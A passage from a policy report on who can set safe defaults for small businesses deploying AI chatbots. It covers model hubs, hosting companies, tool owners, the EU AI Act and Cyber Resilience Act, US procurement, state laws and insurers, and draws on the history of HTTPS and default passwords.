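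It would also be smaller at first if providers protected only new machines. The 6,619 addresses seen on at least 180 days are only 4.4% of all addresses but account for about a quarter or more of the total exposure (6,619 × 180 ÷ 4.8 million). For those servers, Xu and colleagues recommend that providers look for open ports and notify customers. They warn that one round of notices would soon be out of date, since about 770 addresses appear each day and a similar number disappear.

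### What model hubs can control

A model hub such as Hugging Face deals with deployers mainly when they download a model. Before the download, the hub can scan the model's files for hidden code, which protects the deployer's computer. The scan doesn't show whether the model will insult customers or help someone make a weapon. To find that out, the hub would have to run the model and test its answers, which takes far more computing power than scanning and could still miss a harmful ability that appears only after a particular prompt.

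Hubs can also favour safer file formats, as Hugging Face did with safetensors. A sudden ban on the older pickle format would cut off many users, judging by Kellas and colleagues' count of popular collections that offered nothing else. A hub could instead refuse pickle files only in new uploads, or hide them behind a warning when a safer copy exists. Most users would lose nothing under either rule.

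The hub's third tool is access terms, which let publishers on Hugging Face require people to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before downloading a model. This creates a record of who downloaded the model and may discourage casual misuse. But anyone who has accepted the terms can pass the files to others, and the same model may be available elsewhere. Ollama has its own library, so many of its users never visit another hub. Hugging Face can delete unauthorised copies only from its own site.

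Hubs have done less to package safeguards with models. A hub or serving program could download a small classifier along with each chat model and run it unless the deployer opted out. The deployer would pay for the extra computing, and one classifier wouldn't suit every product. But a business that wants a filter and doesn't know where to find one would have one to start with.

### Reaching a deployer that uses no API

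Running a model without an API removes the developer's daily control, but the deployer still gets software from others and usually connects to outside services.

| Layer | What it can still do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train refusals into the next version and package a classifier with it | Can't change copies already downloaded |
| Model hub | Scan files, refuse formats and set conditions for downloading | Has little influence after the download |
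| Maker of the serving program | Require a password for outside connections | Many deployers keep old versions |
| Hosting company | Block open ports and warn customers | Doesn't reach a computer in the deployer's office |
| Makers of MCP kits and applications | Ask for approval and check a server's identity | Only reach agents built with their software |
| Owner of an outside tool | Require a login, cap payments and refuse requests | Controls only its own tool |

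Safeguards set by the owner of an outside tool depend least on which model the deployer chose. Suppose the furniture shop's vendor runs an open-weight model with its refusals removed on a computer in its own office. The model's developer, the hub and the hosting companies have no influence over what the chatbot does. But the payment company can still require a login when the chatbot requests a refund, and hold any large sum until the shop's owner approves it. It can't stop the chatbot from insulting a customer or revealing an address that the vendor keeps on the same computer.

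## Using law, procurement and insurance to set defaults

An intermediary with no commercial reason to switch on a safeguard may still do so if a government requires it, a large customer insists on it or an insurer charges more without it. Some of these requirements change a product's default behavior, while others only make a company document something.

### The US order on federal websites

In June 2015 the White House ordered federal agencies to offer their public websites only over HTTPS. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *The HTTPS-Only Standard*, new sites had to comply at launch and existing ones by 31 December 2016. Agencies were to start with sites that handled personal data or had many visitors. The order also covered sites that contractors ran for agencies. It specified no penalty, but a public dashboard showed which agencies had complied.

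18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) tracked about 1,000 main .gov domains. Over 18 months, the share using HTTPS rose from about 30% to about 75%. The share using HSTS, which makes returning browsers use only HTTPS, rose from 2% to 43%. Adoption was lower among about 26,000 subdomains, many of them abandoned or used only for testing.

Many agencies, including the Census Bureau and the Food and Drug Administration, missed the deadline. Government Technology's *More than 300 Federal .Gov Websites Fail to Meet Domain Encryption Deadline* reports that about 345 sites were still unencrypted, compared with nearly 800 secure ones.

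Encryption was spreading across the web in those months, so some of the rise would have happened anyway. 18F, a technology team inside the government, concluded that the order was essential, but it had helped agencies comply, so it was not a neutral judge. It pointed out that only about 33% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS in October 2016, roughly the same share as the government's when it started.

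Between late 2015 and February 2017, the number without HTTPS fell by 22% among the long-established popular sites that Aas and colleagues followed. Over the same period, the share of federal domains without HTTPS fell from about 70% to 25%, a drop of 64%. Agencies differ from ordinary site owners in many ways, but the gap is large. 18F also saw adoption rise sharply in the final month, especially for HSTS, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

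### Passwords, updates and a pledge

Britain applied the same kind of pressure to manufacturers through rules for internet-connected consumer devices, which took effect on 29 April 2024. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Regulations* lists three requirements. Manufacturers may not use universal or easily guessable default passwords, and they must publish how to report security problems and how long they will provide updates. Only the password requirement changes a setting, so the owner of a new camera gets a better password without doing anything. The other two help only people who read the published information.

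The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* calls the UK's law the world's first on the security of such products, but *The UK Bans Default Passwords* (Schneier, 2024) points out that California banned default passwords in 2018. Schneier argues that one jurisdiction's rule benefits people everywhere, since manufacturers don't make a separate device for each market. The argument is weaker for AI services, because a supplier can switch a filter on for customers in one country and leave it off elsewhere.

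There is little evidence yet of what the British ban achieved. The department commissioned a study of manufacturers' compliance before the rules took effect, which could serve as a baseline for a later survey. IoT Insider reports that the regulator spent the first year encouraging businesses to seek guidance instead of penalising them immediately, and that small manufacturers struggled to update existing stock. A security researcher quoted by Assured (2024) criticised the law for enforcing only three of 13 recommendations.

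The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, is broader. It requires hardware and software within its scope to come with a "secure by default configuration". Where applicable, products must also install security updates automatically and give users an easy way to opt out. A manufacturer can agree on a less secure configuration with a business customer only for a tailor-made product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Products already on the market don't have to meet these design requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, so old devices will keep their old settings, as Amazon's older storage buckets did.

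In May 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, tried persuasion by launching the Secure by Design pledge with 68 software companies. They promised a good-faith effort to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including wider use of two-step login and fewer default passwords. The companies chose their own measures and reported their own results, and nobody could fine them for failing. Those that signed were probably the most willing to improve, so their reports are weak evidence that the pledge changed anything.

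### Who should carry the duty?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally make whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it. Consider the filter that stops the furniture shop's chatbot from revealing other customers' addresses. Suppose the vendor, which serves 12,000 shops, could build and test it for $60,000, while each shop would have to pay a freelancer $300. Placing the duty on the vendor would cost $5 per shop, while placing it on the shops would cost $3.6 million in total and leave the regulator with 12,000 businesses to inspect instead of one.

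This reasoning works less well when the cheapest party doesn't know what the right setting is. The cost per shop of giving someone the duty is then

c + m × L,

where c is the cost of choosing the setting, m is the share of shops for which the choice is wrong, and L is the average loss from a wrong choice. If the model developer imposed one refund limit on every shop, c might be $1. But if that limit were wrong for 40% of shops and each mistake cost $100, the total would be $41. An owner who spends $20 worth of time choosing a limit, and gets it wrong 5% of the time, costs only $25.

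Many shop owners would never choose a refund limit, so a rule could divide the duty. The vendor would have to provide a limit and set it low by default, and the shop would be accountable if it raised the limit. This would also reduce the risk that developers make their systems refuse too much, which they have a strong reason to do if they must pay for every harm but earn very little from each harmless answer.

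A duty also achieves little if the party that could normally prevent the harm at the lowest cost can no longer act. For example, the publisher of an open-weight model can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

### What the EU AI Act changes

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of the AI Act and added a ban. The table shows the duties most relevant to firms that build on other companies' models, as of early December 2026. "Provider" has the legal meaning explained earlier, so a shop that commissions a chatbot under its own name can count as a provider.

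| Duty | Who has to meet it | Applies from | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot tells people that it is AI | Provider of the chatbot | 2 August 2026 | The product's behaviour |
| AI-generated content carries a machine-readable mark | Provider of the system that generates it | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | The product's behaviour |
| Safeguards against sexual images of real people without their consent, and against child abuse material | Provider of a system that could foreseeably produce them | 2 December 2026 | Safeguards in the product, with methods left open |
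| Information for firms that build on a model | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025 | Documents |
| Assessing and reducing large-scale risks | Providers of the most advanced models | 2 August 2025 | Possibly the model's safeguards |
| Human oversight, monitoring and keeping logs | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | The deployer's own practices |

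The first three duties determine what a small deployer receives without asking, though they aren't strictly defaults, because a company can't opt out of them. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms left it to their customers to tell people about the AI, a gap the disclosure rule fills.

The duty to inform other firms is much weaker. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a model's provider must give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* lists the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policies among the minimum contents. A vendor that wrongly believes the model already hides customers' addresses could learn otherwise from the documentation, but it can read it and still do nothing. The furniture shop isn't entitled to the documentation if it only subscribes to a finished chatbot. Free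 and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models.

Enforcement could turn some of these paper duties into technical ones. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to order a model's provider to reduce a risk, and it can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Firms that build on a model can report its provider through a channel described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office doesn't supervise most small vendors, though. National authorities generally supervise chatbots built on another company's model, and the Commission acknowledges that these authorities will need adequate resources.

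The new ban on abusive images is the clearest case of a duty placed on the party best able to prevent harm. A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system intended to make such images, or one that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks it only by using the system to make them. If the furniture shop generates pictures of sofas with a badly protected tool, the provider may have broken the law, but the shop hasn't.

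Most duties on deployers concern high-risk systems, a category that includes many recruitment tools but probably not a chatbot that tracks deliveries. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The log rule sets a minimum for one setting, and the other duties mostly concern staff.

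A firm that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider has to help with documentation and access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one, so a cautious supplier could avoid the work by adding a sentence to its terms.

### State laws, White House commitments and federal bills

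American rules also mostly require documents, but a California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, sets a default. As enacted in 2025, it requires that when operators know a user is a minor, they remind the user by default, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is software. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't affect the furniture shop. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical incidents, and the largest of them to publish their safety frameworks, but it doesn't prescribe any settings for firms that build on their models.

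The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These steps may improve how developers make decisions, but none of them changes the defaults deployers receive.

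Congress has three major proposals before it, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) explains that all three would let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main mechanism | Likely effect on deployers' defaults |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Little |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Possible, if approval depends on built-in safeguards |
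| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Possible, since developers would gain a reason to add safeguards |

### What public buyers can demand

A government can also set terms as a customer, without regulating everyone. Because the 2015 order covered sites run by contractors, a web company that wanted federal work had to provide HTTPS. It could then offer the same setup to its other customers at little extra cost, though nobody seems to have measured how often companies did this.

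Purchasing rules for AI can work the same way if they specify a technical result. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write contracts that bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, which makes keeping that data out of training the default. In its December 2025 guidance on "unbiased" language models, the office instead asked mainly for documents, such as the supplier's acceptable use policy and a summary of the model.

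Public buyers can also hinder a safeguard. 18F advised agencies to authorise basic certificates, which were cheap or free and easy to automate. It had found that expensive certificates added bureaucracy but little or no security.

### Certificates for products and for management

Certification lets a buyer rely on someone else's inspection, but its value depends on what the inspector examines. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how an organisation assigns responsibility and handles risk. A chatbot vendor could hold that certificate and still ship its product with the address filter off. To promote a default, a certifier would have to test the product as an ordinary customer would install it, without changing the settings.

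Technical standards also take a long time to write. According to Cooley, late standards were the main reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, by 16 months for systems such as recruitment tools. The Cyber Resilience Act may run into similar trouble, because a further group of its standards is scheduled for 30 October 2027, six weeks before manufacturers have to comply in full (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

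### What insurers require and exclude

Insurers have a direct interest in safeguards that work, because they pay for customers' covered losses. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers began to ask for two-step login before selling or renewing a policy. This probably led some firms to adopt it after ignoring years of advice. But *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) found little evidence that insurance had so far improved security across the economy.

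Insurers often rely on what customers write on a form, which may be inaccurate. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had said it used two-step login but had used it only to protect its firewall. The parties agreed to cancel the policy. The dispute gave other customers a reason to answer truthfully, but Travelers had discovered the problem only after the attack.

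AI insurance is newer, and some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion leaves more of the risk with the deployer but doesn't specify which safeguards to adopt. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, takes a more useful approach by linking cover for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes tests of how the agent behaves. These audits reach only companies that seek this cover, and the claims record is too short to show which of the standard's requirements reduce losses.

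Insurers can also offer small deployers only a limited discount for adding a safeguard. Suppose the address filter cuts a shop's yearly risk of a $20,000 claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer saves $200 a year on average and can't offer a much larger discount, so a shop that has to pay a freelancer $300 to add the filter wouldn't recover the full cost in the first year. But the vendor can protect all 12,000 shops for $60,000 and save $2.4 million a year in expected claims. An insurer would therefore achieve much more by covering the vendor and requiring it to add the filter. Even then, the savings exclude harm that never leads to a claim, such as when a customer's address leaks and the customer never finds out.

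### Do mandates freeze weak safeguards?

Critics often object that mandates tie everyone to whatever method looked best when officials wrote the rule. In the 1980s, European authorities and major computer companies backed a set of network protocols called OSI. OSI's designers tried to complete the specifications before working versions existed, and the result was so complex that different companies' products had trouble working together. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the committees writing OSI standards ended up coordinating by email over TCP/IP, the rival that OSI was supposed to replace. Official mandates for OSI then faded in the US and Europe.

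In cryptography, a good method can become outdated quickly. If a law had required the P-256 keys that Chrome is now phasing out, certificate authorities would have had to choose between obeying the law and keeping Chrome's users.

Rules can avoid this by specifying the outcome and leaving the method open. The 2015 order did so in part, since it named HTTPS but told agencies to set up their sites so they could quickly change certificates, ciphers and protocol versions. The EU's ban on abusive images goes further. Its preamble lists possible measures, including refusal training, filters and usage restrictions, without requiring any of them. The measures a provider chooses must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so a filter that was good enough in 2026 may not be in 2029.

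This flexibility is harder on small companies. A vendor with five employees may not know what the state of the art is and would probably prefer a list of settings to copy. As a compromise, the AI Act lets model providers demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice or by showing that another method is adequate. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code. A similar code for chatbot vendors could recommend specific default settings and be updated as attacks change, without a new law.
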